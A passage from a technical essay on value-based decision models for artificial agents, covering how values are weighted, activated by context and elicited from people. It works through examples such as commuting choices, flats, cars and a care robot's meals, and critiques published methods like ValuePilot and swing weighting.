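P is the plan's probability of success and E is its cost. A goal's weight is its importance, and a value's weight is its importance to the agent plus the degree to which society shares it. Suppose the candy has a weight of 0.6 for Max, honesty has a weight of 0.8, and E is 1 for each plan. Stealing has a 90% chance of success but threatens honesty, so it scores 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.18. Asking Mary has a 50% chance and threatens no value, so it scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and Max asks. If honesty had a weight of only 0.2, stealing would score 0.36 and he would take the candy.

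When a plan does more harm than good, the formula wrongly scores it higher if it is less likely to succeed or has a higher cost. If Max's chance of getting away with the theft falls to 10%, its score rises from −0.18 to −0.02, because P also scales down the self-reproach. Doubling the cost of the theft raises its score from −0.18 to −0.09. A designer could fix both problems by subtracting the cost instead of dividing by it, and by counting the dishonesty of an attempt in full whether or not it succeeds. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested the model when they published it.

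Someone also has to write the violation conditions. "Taking something that belongs to another person" covers stealing a candy but not publishing a misleading advertisement, so an agent with only that condition could deceive its customers without putting honesty at stake. Since a condition either holds or doesn't, stealing a candy and stealing a car threaten honesty equally unless the designer gives them separate values.

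### Recognizing values in a description

A program can also learn to recognize relevant values from text, so the designer doesn't have to list every condition. In ValuePilot, Luo and colleagues use one network both to recognize values and to score actions. An encoder from the T5 language model converts the scenario's description into vectors. An attention layer relates the scenario to the actions, and a small network then scores the scenario from −1 to +1 on each of the six values.

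On test scenarios, 66.7% of the network's scores were within 0.2 of the label, so about two of the six scores in a typical scenario were further off. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the four general language models tested, reached 51.6%. The comparison favours ValuePilot's network because it was trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels, whereas the general models had only written instructions.

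ValuePilot then mixes the scenario's score on each value with a measure of how closely its size matches the user's preference, as it does for actions. If the result is *r*, the situation multiplier for that value is

1/(1 + e^(−|r|))

This equals 0.5 when *r* is 0 and about 0.73 when *r* is 1 or −1. It never falls below 0.5, so no value is switched off. A value can get at most 46% more weight than a completely irrelevant one. By comparison, cancelling the meeting on the wet morning cut the activation of a presentable appearance to a quarter.

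The multiplier also responds less to danger than to safety. For a user who rates safety at the maximum, a scenario with a safety score of +1 gets a multiplier of 0.73, but one with a score of −1 gets only 0.60, because the mixing step shrinks negative scores before the formula removes their sign. A kitchen fire would therefore activate safety less than an evening in a locked house. A designer could correct this by calculating activation from the absolute value of the scenario's original score.

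Even so, the multiplier seems to help. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the similarity between ValuePilot's rankings and those of 40 people fell from 73.2% to 70.0%.

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez, in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* (2025), apply value recognition to the options instead of the situation. They fine-tuned BERT, another language model, to detect which of Schwartz's 19 refined values a text promotes or demotes. In their case study, simulated British voters choose between Labour and the Conservatives based on a short summary of each party's ideology. No outside observer has to tell the voters what each party stands for, but the voters have no separate information about what matters at this election. If a hospital crisis has made health care urgent but neither summary mentions hospitals, the crisis has no effect on the vote. Rewording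 a summary could also change the result, even if what the party would do stayed the same.

### Learning activation from behaviour

In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use records of what people did to learn how context activates values. They represent activation as a list of ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's basic values. In their example, a person may generally value both self-direction and hedonism, but after an exhausting day at work, hedonism becomes active and suppresses self-direction.

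Just telling a language model someone's values doesn't reproduce this. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play an IT professional who is groggy and stressed after a day of debugging and junk food. He could go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep or meet friends at a bar. With self-direction at 0.9 and hedonism at 0.5 or below, the model chose the gym almost every time. With hedonism at 0.6, it still chose the gym in 93% of trials. They consider this unrealistic, which is plausible, but they had no human answers to this question to compare it with.

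Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of real behaviour to propose several actions. A separate network, the verifier, scores how well each action fits the context and the person's values, and the system takes the highest-scoring one. They trained the verifier on real combinations of context, values and action, so that the language model wouldn't score its own proposals.

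The training and test data consisted of 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and the location app Foursquare, with 10% of the users reserved for the final test. The systems had to predict users' ratings, the sentiment of their comments and the type of place they would visit next. The last column of the table shows how much the spread of values among the simulated people differs from that among the real people, so zero is ideal.

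| System | Yelp ratings correct | Reddit sentiment correct | Next place correct | Difference in spread of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play by prompt | 35% | 40% | 5% | +10.3% |
| Prompted reasoning about values, four rounds | 42% | 31% | 2% | −40.7% |
| Fine-tuned model without verifier | 43% | 52% | 23% | +28.0% |
| Fine-tuned model with verifier | 47% | 53% | 32% | +1.1% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because the prompted systems used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, without the extra training. The verifier improved predictions of places considerably and of ratings slightly, but made almost no difference to predictions of Reddit sentiment. The table leaves out the sentiment of Yelp reviews, on which the full system reached 36% and prompted reasoning 38%.

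The result for prompted reasoning is a reason for caution about letting a language model decide which values matter. In each round, the model proposed further actions, scored all of them against the person's values and kept the best one. The spread of values among the simulated people was 107% of the real spread with no rounds, 76% after one and 51% after eight. The simulated people also moved towards the extremes on most values. Repeatedly asking which action best fits a person's values seems to have exaggerated the simulated people's strongest values.

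Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the full system's figure of +1.1% may not mean that it was accurate for each value. The prompted system with no rounds of reasoning also came within about 7% of the real spread on average, but its spread was 33% of the real figure for hedonism and 219% for security.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from activation. Adding the verifier lets the system use a network trained on human behaviour to choose among several proposals, which might improve predictions even if the same values were active in every context. Zhang and colleagues treated the verifier's attention weights as activations. Averaged over whole forums, these weights differed little between Reddit forums for debate, unpopular opinions and simple explanations. They did differ for single words, such as "creativity" for achievement and "confused"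 for conformity. A stronger test would fix the activations at each person's average and see whether the predictions got worse.

### Overlooked values and sudden switches

In a weighted sum, an overlooked value has the same effect as an irrelevant one. If the woman forgets about her appearance on the wet morning, its activation is 0 instead of 1. Cycling then scores 1.8, the bus 0.3 and the taxi −1.2, so she cycles and arrives drenched. She can't tell from the totals that a value is missing. Cycling seems to win by a wide margin because the sum leaves out the value that counts most against it.

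Including an irrelevant value often does less damage than omitting a relevant one. If she wrongly gives company an activation of 0.5, its effective weight is 0.05, which adds 0.25 to the bus's utility and 0.10 to the taxi's, and the ranking stays the same. Designers therefore have a reason to keep doubtful values at a low activation instead of dropping them, and ValuePilot's minimum of 0.5 is an extreme version of that policy. But many small irrelevant values can together outweigh one important value, so a designer can't just activate every value.

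A better safeguard is to check the winning action against every leaf value, including the inactive ones, before carrying it out. Cycling has an effect score of −8 on appearance, which should prompt the woman to ask whether her appearance matters today. If it does, she activates that value and recalculates the totals. With a handful of leaves, this takes little time. The check fails if the tree has no leaf for the relevant value, or if the effect score is wrong as well.

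A strict cut-off causes a different problem, because a tiny change in an estimate can reverse the ranking. Suppose the meeting may move online, and the woman treats her appearance as fully active if the chance of meeting the client in person is at least 50%, and inactive otherwise. Cycling beats the bus by 1.5 points if she puts the chance at 49%, but loses by 0.7 if she puts it at 51%. The comparison shifts by 2.2 points, even though her estimate may be only a guess.

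If she instead sets α, the activation of a presentable appearance, equal to the chance of meeting in person, the totals change gradually. Cycling scores 1.8 − 1.6α and the bus scores 0.3 + 0.6α, so they are equal when α is about 0.68. Her choice still switches from cycling to the bus at that point, since she must pick one or the other, but the totals near it are almost equal, so a small error in her estimate loses her little utility.

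The villagers' filter has the same kind of cut-off. With a margin δ of 5, it ignores a value with a priority of 54 when another has a priority of 60, but if the lower priority is 56, it counts both values equally. The violation conditions of Battaglino and colleagues also activate a value all at once. That may be right for a value like honesty, where the designer wants a clear line, but the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on where she draws it.

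### Preferences that go in a circle

Activation can also depend on which options the agent is comparing. People often notice whatever differs most between two options, and a designer might copy this to save computation. The results can be inconsistent even if every effect score is correct.

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats, and quiet, light and space are equally important to her in the long run.

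| Flat | Quiet | Light | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When she compares two flats, she activates only the value on which they differ most. A and B differ by 2 on quiet and by 1 on each of the other values, so she prefers A for its quiet. B and C differ most on light, and she prefers B. C and A differ most on space, and she prefers C. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so she has no favourite.

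If she compares the flats one pair at a time and keeps the winner, she always ends up with the flat she looks at last. Starting with A and B, she keeps A and then gives it up for C. Starting with B and C, she ends up with A, and starting with C and A, she ends up with B. She could also lose money. If she has reserved B and will pay €10 each time to switch to a flat she prefers, she will move to A, then to C, then back to B, spending €30 to end up with the flat she started with.

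This can't happen if the activations are the same in every comparison. Each flat then has a single total, and if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. With all three values equally active, the flats tie at 6. She may still have trouble deciding, but she won't pay to end up back at the flat she started with.

One remedy is to set the activations once for the whole set of options. This prevents cycles within the set, but an irrelevant option can still change the winner. For example, she might activate whichever value varies most across all the flats on offer. If a fourth flat scores −5 for quiet, 2 for light and 2 for space, quiet varies most and A wins. If it scores 2 for quiet, −5 for light and 2 for space, light varies most and B wins. She would never take the fourth flat in either case, but its scores determine which of the others she takes.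 The check for overlooked values carries a milder form of this risk, because a bad option can prompt her to activate a value she had left out. She can reduce the risk by asking whether that value would still matter today without the bad option.

Activations that depend only on the situation and the person avoid both problems. ValuePilot's multiplier qualifies because it is the same for every action in a scenario. Cranefield and colleagues' robot avoids cycles differently, by giving each meal a single total based on the value states that meal would leave behind. The robot may serve pizza on Monday, the frozen meal on Tuesday and pizza again on Thursday, but this isn't a cycle of preferences, because the user's needs change between meals.

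## Setting long-term weights and passing them down to the leaves

The long-term weights should stay the same while activations change from day to day. A designer can therefore take time to set them, and any mistake will affect every later choice. People usually find it easier to say how much they care about health than about a bike ride, so weighting often starts at the top of the tree. The designer then needs a rule for passing the weights down to the leaves.

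### Products or inheritance

In decision analysis, the weights at each branching add up to 1, and a leaf's weight is the product of the weights on the path down to it. Suppose the woman with the nine o'clock meeting gives health a weight of 0.4, and three quarters of that goes to exercise and one quarter to company. Exercise gets 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and company gets 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which are the long-term weights she used on the wet morning. Money, the environment and her appearance each have a weight of 0.2 and one leaf. The leaf weights add up to 1 however many levels the tree has.

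Heidari and colleagues instead give every leaf the same importance as its root. The two rules give different results when one value has more leaves than another. Suppose wealth and health are equally important, but wealth has one leaf and health has four. One action scores +10 on the wealth leaf and nothing elsewhere, and another scores +4 on each of the health leaves.

| | Product rule | Inheritance |
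|---|---|---|
| Weight of the wealth leaf | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each health leaf | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Total weight of the health leaves | 0.5 | 2 |
| Summed utility of the wealth action | **5** | 5 |
| Summed utility of the health action | 2 | **8** |

Under inheritance, health counts four times as much as wealth just because someone described it in more detail. This does no harm in the fishing village, because the villagers don't add up scores and the leaves are alternative ways of serving a value. A villager can satisfy universalism by either fishing or caring for the elderly. The product rule suits leaves that are parts of a value, as exercise and sleep are parts of health. To use inherited importances in a weighted sum, a designer should first divide each one by the number of leaves under its root.

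The product rule also has a drawback. If the designer adds a fifth leaf to health, the combined weight of the other four has to fall, so she has to ask the user about all five again.

### Asking people for weights

The simplest method is direct rating. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) had people rank four attributes of a car, give the most important one 100 points and rate the others in proportion. If someone gives price 100, fuel economy 50, performance 30 and style 20, dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1.

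Swing weighting bases each attribute's weight on how much the differences between the options on that attribute matter, instead of how much the attribute matters in general. The three cars in the table come from one of Monat's examples, but the buyer's answers in the last two columns are invented.

| Attribute | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier | Points for the swing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
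| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 80 | 0.32 |

1. The buyer imagines a car that combines the worst levels in the table: $16,100, 22 miles per gallon, 5 for performance and 4 for style.
2. The analyst asks which attribute she would raise to its best level if she could raise only one. She chooses performance, from 5 to 8, and that swing gets 100 points.
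3. She says which attribute she would raise next, and so on until she has ranked all four.
4. She compares each remaining swing with the first. Raising style from 4 to 7 is worth 80% as much to her as the swing in performance, so it gets 80 points. Saving $200 gets only 20.
5. The analyst divides each number by the total of 250 to get the weights.

An analyst can also ask the buyer to weight a whole branch, but then the buyer has to imagine every leaf under it moving from worst to best at once. It is usually easier to weight the leaves and add their weights to get the branch's weight.

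An analyst can work out the weights from trade-off questions, so the buyer never has to state one. Suppose the price scale runs from 0 at $20,000 to 10 at $12,000, so each point is worth $800, and the fuel scale runs from 0 at 12 miles per gallon to 10 at 35, so each point is worth 2.3 miles per gallon. The analyst asks how much more the buyer would pay for a car that does an extra 4.6 miles per gallon. If she would pay at most $800, one point on price is worth two points on fuel economy to her, so price has twice the weight. Three answers like this are enough to determine four weights, provided that every point on a scale is worth the same.

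If the buyer can rank the swings but doesn't want to put numbers on them, the analyst can use *rank-order centroid* weights. Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron recommended these in *SMARTS and SMARTER* (1994). With *n* values, the one in position *k* gets

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

For four values, this gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These are the averages of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. They are a reasonable guess when the analyst knows only the ranking, but they can be far off for a particular person. For example, if someone barely prefers her first value to her fourth, the first still gets about eight times the weight.

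### Why a weight needs a range

Suppose a score for money saved runs from 0 to 10 over a range of €20, and money has a weight of 0.2. Each euro is worth half a point and adds 0.1 to an action's total. If the designer spreads the same 10 points over €10 and keeps the weight, each euro adds 0.2. This doubles a euro's influence without her asking anyone whether money matters more. To undo this, she would have to halve money's weight and then rescale all the weights to add up to 1. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* gives the general rule that the weights in a weighted sum must be proportional to the relative value of a one-unit change on each scale.

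Monat shows what happens when an analyst ignores this. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other attributes 0.1. The analyst then uses *local scales*, on which the worst of the three cars scores 0 on each attribute and the best scores 10. The cheapest car therefore gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0, although their prices differ by only $200. The correct adjustment multiplies each weight by the attribute's range among the three cars, divided by the range the buyer had in mind when she gave the weight. Monat assumes that she had a price range of $8,000 in mind.

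| Adjustment for range | Weight of price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | **7.0** |
| Partial | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | **5.1** |
| Full | 0.18 | **8.2** | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Monat prints 0.3 for the Accord in the first row, but the weights and scores give 3.0. Without an adjustment, the buyer gets the Cavalier to save $200, though it is worse than the Accord on everything except price. With the partial adjustment, the buyer still gets the Cavalier.

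### Experiments on neglected ranges

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on whether people adjust an attribute's weight when its range changes. They did not adjust it with direct rating, and adjusted it less than they should have with swing weighting and trade-off questions. On an index in Monat's review, where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, direct rating scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and trade-off questions 0.63 to 0.78. Trade-off questions were also biased toward the most important attribute, giving it more weight than the other two methods did.

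Two years earlier, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) had found too little adjustment with both methods they tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. Monat puts their average at 0.34. The bias was smaller when they derived the weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, added the popular analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons. This process was significantly less sensitive to range than swing weighting or trade-off questions.

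The partial adjustment in the table has an index of 0.62, which overstates how far the weight of price moved. That weight falls from 0.70 to 0.51, a little over a third of the way to the 0.18 it should reach. The index is higher because Monat's formula seems to use the ratio of price's weight to the combined weight of the other attributes. That ratio falls from 2.33 to 1.03, about 62% of the way to the 0.22 it should reach.

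People may ignore the range of the available options because they already have another range in mind. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) concluded from two experiments that people think of a plausible range and don't change their weights when the options change slightly. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron that fit this explanation. The range had no effect on the weights in five of them, but it had a large effect in the sixth, which used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills that people couldn't relate to anything they knew.

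Monat therefore proposes keeping people's weights and changing the scales. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000, which score 10 and 0. The three cars then score between 4.9 and 5.1 on price, so even a weight of 0.7 can't make a $200 difference decisive.

Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at a technical university, using the same cars priced $7,000 higher. With fixed scales and direct ratings, everyone's weights put the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, the Accord still came first for 98% of people, but the Cavalier came ahead of the Saturn for six. In a similar test with television sets, 23% of people preferred the "wrong" one of the two weaker sets. A test with electric guitars showed little difference between the methods.

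The perfect score for fixed scales is less impressive than it looks. On a typical participant's scales, the Cavalier led the Saturn by 0.08 points on price and trailed it by a full point on style. The Cavalier could win only if price had at least 13 times the weight of style, so almost any weights would have passed the test. Monat also chose cases in which local scales were likely to fail and decided which answers were right, though a buyer might reasonably prefer $100 to one more mile per gallon and a slightly more stylish car.

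Still, fixed scales are better for an agent that reuses its tree, because the options change every day and a weight can only be long-term if +10 for money saved always means the same amount of money. Swing weights can be combined with fixed scales if the analyst asks about the swing across the whole scale, from $20,000 to $12,000, so that the weight and the score refer to the same range. Monat doubts that the two should be combined because this might count the range twice. That happens if the analyst asks about the $200 swing among the three cars and then scores them on the $8,000 scale.

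Fixed scales still need occasional updating. In 1973, one of Monat's colleagues considered 15 cents an excellent price for a gallon of petrol and 40 cents a terrible one. By the time of the paper, his limits were $1.25 and $4.00. His range had grown from 25 cents to $2.75, so if the weight stayed the same, a one-cent difference counted for an eleventh as much as before.

### Splitting a branch

People also tend to give an objective more weight when it is split into more attributes, a milder version of the error that inheritance causes in a weighted sum. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight value trees that described the same three objectives with three, four, five or six attributes in total. The more detailed parts of a tree got significantly more weight. This happened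 with several weighting methods, though less when people judged whole options and the analyst worked out the weights from those judgments. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it come to mind more easily.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) assume that people start with equal weights at each branching and then move towards their real preferences, but stop too soon. This mechanism would allow the weights to be corrected.

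Suppose wealth and health really matter equally to a user, and health has four leaves. If she weights all five leaves in one list, she starts from 0.2 for each. Wealth should rise to 0.5, but if she adjusts only halfway, it ends up at 0.35 and health gets 0.65. If she first divides the weight between wealth and health, she starts from 0.5 for each, which is already correct. The designer can find how far she adjusts by asking her both ways. Her starting points for wealth differ by 0.3 and her answers by 0.15, so she adjusts halfway. The designer can then correct her answer from the list to (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.5.

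This correction depends on her adjusting by the same proportion everywhere. Weighting from the top down doesn't remove the bias either. If the right weights are 0.8 for wealth and 0.2 for health, someone who starts at 0.5 for each and adjusts only halfway will give 0.65 and 0.35. Asking for the weights with two differently drawn trees is worthwhile even if the designer doesn't plan to correct them by formula, because a large gap between the answers shows which weights to discuss with the user.

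### When rough weights are good enough

Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) suggests that setting weights carefully may be unnecessary. Dawes compared ways of predicting outcomes from several pieces of information. In one case, 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 others from ten facts about each, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Putting the ten facts on a standard scale and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights fitted by regression gave only 0.57 on new cases, and even random weights with the right signs gave 0.51.

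Equal weights did less well at telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their answers to a questionnaire, reaching 0.34 against 0.46 for fitted weights. Even so, choosing the right variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction have generally proved more important than finding the exact weights.

This works best when the variables are positively correlated. A student with good test scores usually has good earlier grades too, so she comes out near the top with almost any weights. The actions someone is seriously considering often lack this correlation. If they are all Pareto-optimal, like the three journeys on the wet morning, which one ranks first depends on the weights.

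With the woman's effective weights, the bus scored 0.9 and cycling 0.2. If she weights the four active leaves equally, their scores add up to 6 for cycling, 5 for the bus and −4 for the taxi, so she cycles to her meeting in the rain.

Dawes could also check the predictions against grades. The woman's choice has no such check, because her weights partly determine which journey is better for her. If she says a dry coat matters more than the fare, equal weights are wrong for her, even if they predict other people's choices well.

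Standardizing can also cause trouble because it usually means dividing each score by its spread among the candidates, which gives a small difference in price the same influence as a large difference in performance. For Monat's cars, this would repeat the mistake made with local scales.

Dawes's result therefore applies best to a first selection from many options, where options that score well on one leaf mostly score well on the others and narrowly missing the best option does little harm. An agent could use equal weights on fixed scales to cut 200 flats down to 20. For the final choice, the designer can vary the weights within the range the user finds plausible. If the same flat ranks first throughout that range, more precise weights would not change the choice.

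### Constraints from Schwartz's circle

A designer can use psychological theory to rule out some combinations of weights instead of asking for every weight. Heidari and colleagues number Schwartz's ten values around the circle, from universalism (1) and self-direction (2) through power (6) to benevolence (10), and give each an importance from 0 to 100. They then impose two conditions that both depend on a constant *c*, which they set to 20.

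Under the first condition, the importances of any two values can differ by at most *c* times the number of steps between them, counted the shorter way round the circle. If *c* is 20 and universalism has an importance of 70, its neighbours self-direction and benevolence must be between 50 and 90. Stimulation, two steps away, must be at least 30, and tradition, three steps away, at least 10.

The second condition is that the importances of opposite values must add up to between 100 − c/2 and 100 + c/2, which is 90 to 110 here. With universalism at 70, power must be between 20 and 40. If the designer leaves out one value of a pair by setting it to zero, the other must have an importance of at least 50. Power and universalism add up to 110 in one version of the fishing village and 90 in the other, so both versions meet this condition.

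In checking the first condition, a program must skip values that the designer has left out. Otherwise, both villages would break the condition, because self-direction is at 50 next to stimulation at 0. The program must also correct the formula for finding opposites, which gives 0 for achievement instead of 10, the number for benevolence.

The constraints are useful for creating a population of simulated people with plausible personalities, but less suitable for recording what a real person wants. Schwartz's circle describes tendencies across many people, and some individuals are exceptions. A politician who cares a great deal about both power and universalism might rate them at 80 each, and someone indifferent to both might rate them at 20, but the second condition forbids both answers. When a real user gives an unusual combination, a designer should check that the person understood the question,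 and keep the answer if they did.

The importances also have to be scaled to add up to 1 before they can serve as weights in the sum. In the power-oriented village, they are 80 for power, 50 each for self-direction and tradition, and 30 for universalism. Dividing each by the total of 210 gives weights of 0.38, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.14, which the designer could pass down to the leaves with the product rule.

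### Learning weights from behaviour

A program can also infer weights from what someone does. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method. First, a neural network learns the effect scores for each value from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with how much better one sequence serves that value than the other. The program then guesses a set of weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each situation. It adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the comparison.

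They tested the method on two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people and preparing equipment, guided by professionalism and by proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible. In Roadworld, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network (714 segments) according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table shows some of the 16 simulated agents. The last column gives the share of random pairs of action sequences that the learned scores and weights rank correctly.

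| Simulation | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Roadworld (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| Roadworld | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

For all six firefighters, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The drivers' weights were harder to learn. The driver in the last row gives sustainability no weight, but the program learned a weight of 0.148 for it. Even so, the learned weights led to the same routes as the true ones. Roads that save time in Roadworld also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants only to arrive early behaves much like one who also wants to save fuel.

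As Dawes found, the exact weights hardly affect the choice when values rise and fall together, so the choice reveals little about the weights. The learned weights are good enough to predict the driver's routes on these roads, but they could mislead an agent that applies them to a new motorway where driving faster burns more fuel, or that uses them to tell the driver what he cares about.

A learned weight also depends on the units of the scores. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The motorway has the higher weighted sum, −5.4 against −5.6, although it is slower. If time were measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double, and with the same weights the city route would have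 the higher sum, −9.2 against −9.6.

These tests were easier than learning from people would be. The simulated agents actually chose by a weighted sum, and all of them shared the same effect scores. The program also had each agent's full decision rule, but would have to estimate a real person's from a limited number of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the results apply to real data.

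Their method also learns one set of weights for all situations. They plan to add context, so that a driver could favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. Without context, the program learns something closer to an average effective weight than to a long-term weight. If most of the records come from mornings when the driver was late for work, he will seem to care more about speed than he does.

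### Combining weight and activation

The general formula multiplies weight and activation instead of adding them. With addition, company would still have counted on the wet morning, when its activation was 0, because its weight was 0.1.

After the multiplication, the effective weights usually no longer add up to 1. On the wet morning, they add up to 0.55. Dividing each weight by 0.55 keeps the ranking the same but raises the totals from 0.9 to 1.64 for the bus, from 0.4 to 0.73 for the taxi and from 0.2 to 0.36 for cycling.

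This kind of renormalizing does matter if the agent compares a total with a fixed threshold. Suppose the agent acts without asking the user only when the best action scores at least 1. The bus misses the threshold before renormalizing and passes it afterwards. In an extreme case, company is the only active value, with an activation of 0.1. The bus then scores 0.05, but renormalizing gives company a weight of 1 and the bus a score of 5. The agent would treat a trivial matter as if it mattered as much as everything else in the tree combined. A designer who uses thresholds should therefore leave the effective weights as they are.

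Renormalizing within a branch can change the ranking. If company is inactive, a program might pass its share of health's weight to exercise, raising the long-term weight of exercise from 0.3 to 0.4. With an activation of 0.5, exercise then has an effective weight of 0.20 instead of 0.15. The bus still comes first, with 1.0, but cycling rises to 0.6 and overtakes the taxi, which stays at 0.4. This would change the woman's choice, because she rejects the bus as unreliable and takes the next option. Passing on the share makes sense if health matters as much as ever this morning and exercise is the only way left to serve it. But exercise should keep its original weight if health matters less when no company is available.

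Activations based on unmet needs may also already include the value's importance, so multiplying them by importance can count it twice. In Heidari and colleagues' tank model, for example, importance sets the level below which a value needs attention. Two values with importances of 50 and 80, both at a level of 20, have priorities of 60 and 75. If a designer uses these priorities as activations and multiplies them by the importances, the second value gets twice the effective weight of the first, although it is only 1.6 times as important.

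Squaring the shortfalls, as Cranefield and colleagues' care robot does, can exaggerate the difference further. Suppose two values both have a state of 50, and the designer gives the more important one a target of 100 and the other a target of 80. The squared shortfalls are 2,500 and 900. If she also gives the first value twice the weight, it counts 5.6 times as much as the second. She can avoid this by giving all values the same target and expressing importance only through the weights, or by keeping the different targets and leaving out the weights. To check for double counting, she can set every value to the same state and see whether the effective weights have the ratios she intended.

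## Adding up the scores and ranking the actions

Once every leaf has an effective weight, an agent only has to multiply each action's leaf scores by those weights, add the results and sort the actions by their totals. This always produces a top-ranked action, even when a small change in one weight would produce a different one, or when the user's values interact in a way that no sum can represent.

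### Ranking the meals

The table shows weighted totals of the scores that Cranefield and colleagues gave their care robot's meals for desire, wealth, sustainability and health. The first set of totals uses a weight of 1 for every value, and the second uses 0.7 for desire and 0.1 for each of the others.

| Meal | All weights 1 | Desire 0.7, others 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | **28** | 8.8 |
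| Toast | 14 | 4.4 |
| Local pizza, on foot | 9 | **12.9** |
| Local pizza, by car | 2 | 12.2 |
| Chain pizza | 0 | 12.0 |

The frozen meal, for example, gets 10 − 7 + 15 + 10 = 28 with equal weights and 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × (−7 + 15 + 10) = 8.8 with the second set, which gives desire a weight of 0.7. Only totals in the same column are comparable. The frozen meal has twice as many points as toast with equal weights, but drops to fourth place, behind all the pizzas, with the second set.

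To find where the lead changes, let *d* be the weight of desire and divide the rest equally among the other three values. The frozen meal's other scores add up to 18, so its total is 10d + 18(1 − d)/3. For local pizza on foot, the other scores add up to −11, so the total is 20d − 11(1 − d)/3. The two totals are equal when *d* is about 0.49. If rain forces the robot to drive half the time, pizza wins only if *d* is above about 0.52. If the robot always has to drive, the threshold is about 0.55.

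Every ranking needs a sensitivity check like this. If a user says desire carries between 0.2 and 0.4 of the total weight, he should get the frozen meal, but if he says between 0.4 and 0.6, the designer should ask him more about desire before trusting the result.

She should then repeat the check for the other weights. In the next table, one weight at a time changes from 0.25, and the other three share the remaining weight equally.

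| Weight that changes | The frozen meal leads while it is | Otherwise the leader is |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | below 0.49 | Local pizza, on foot |
| Wealth | below 0.53 | Toast |
| Sustainability | below 0.56 | Toast |
| Health | above 0.09 | Toast |

The frozen meal keeps its lead unless the weight on health falls by almost two thirds or one of the other three weights roughly doubles. But changing one weight at a time can miss results that depend on two. For example, chain pizza never leads in the table, but it comes first if desire has a weight of 0.7, wealth has 0.3 and the other two values have zero. It then scores 11, against 8 for local pizza and 4.9 for the frozen meal.

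The same arithmetic can test a published result. Cranefield and colleagues report that chain pizza becomes the best choice when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter. They explain this by its lower cost, but it is cheaper only than local pizza. The frozen meal costs less than either, so giving wealth more weight widens its lead over chain pizza. In a weighted sum without sustainability, chain pizza beats the frozen meal only if

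10 × (weight of desire) > 3 × (weight of wealth) + 15 × (weight of health).

If wealth matters more than desire, health must matter less than half as much as desire. Cranefield and colleagues don't report the weights for this case, so their program may have used a low weight for health.

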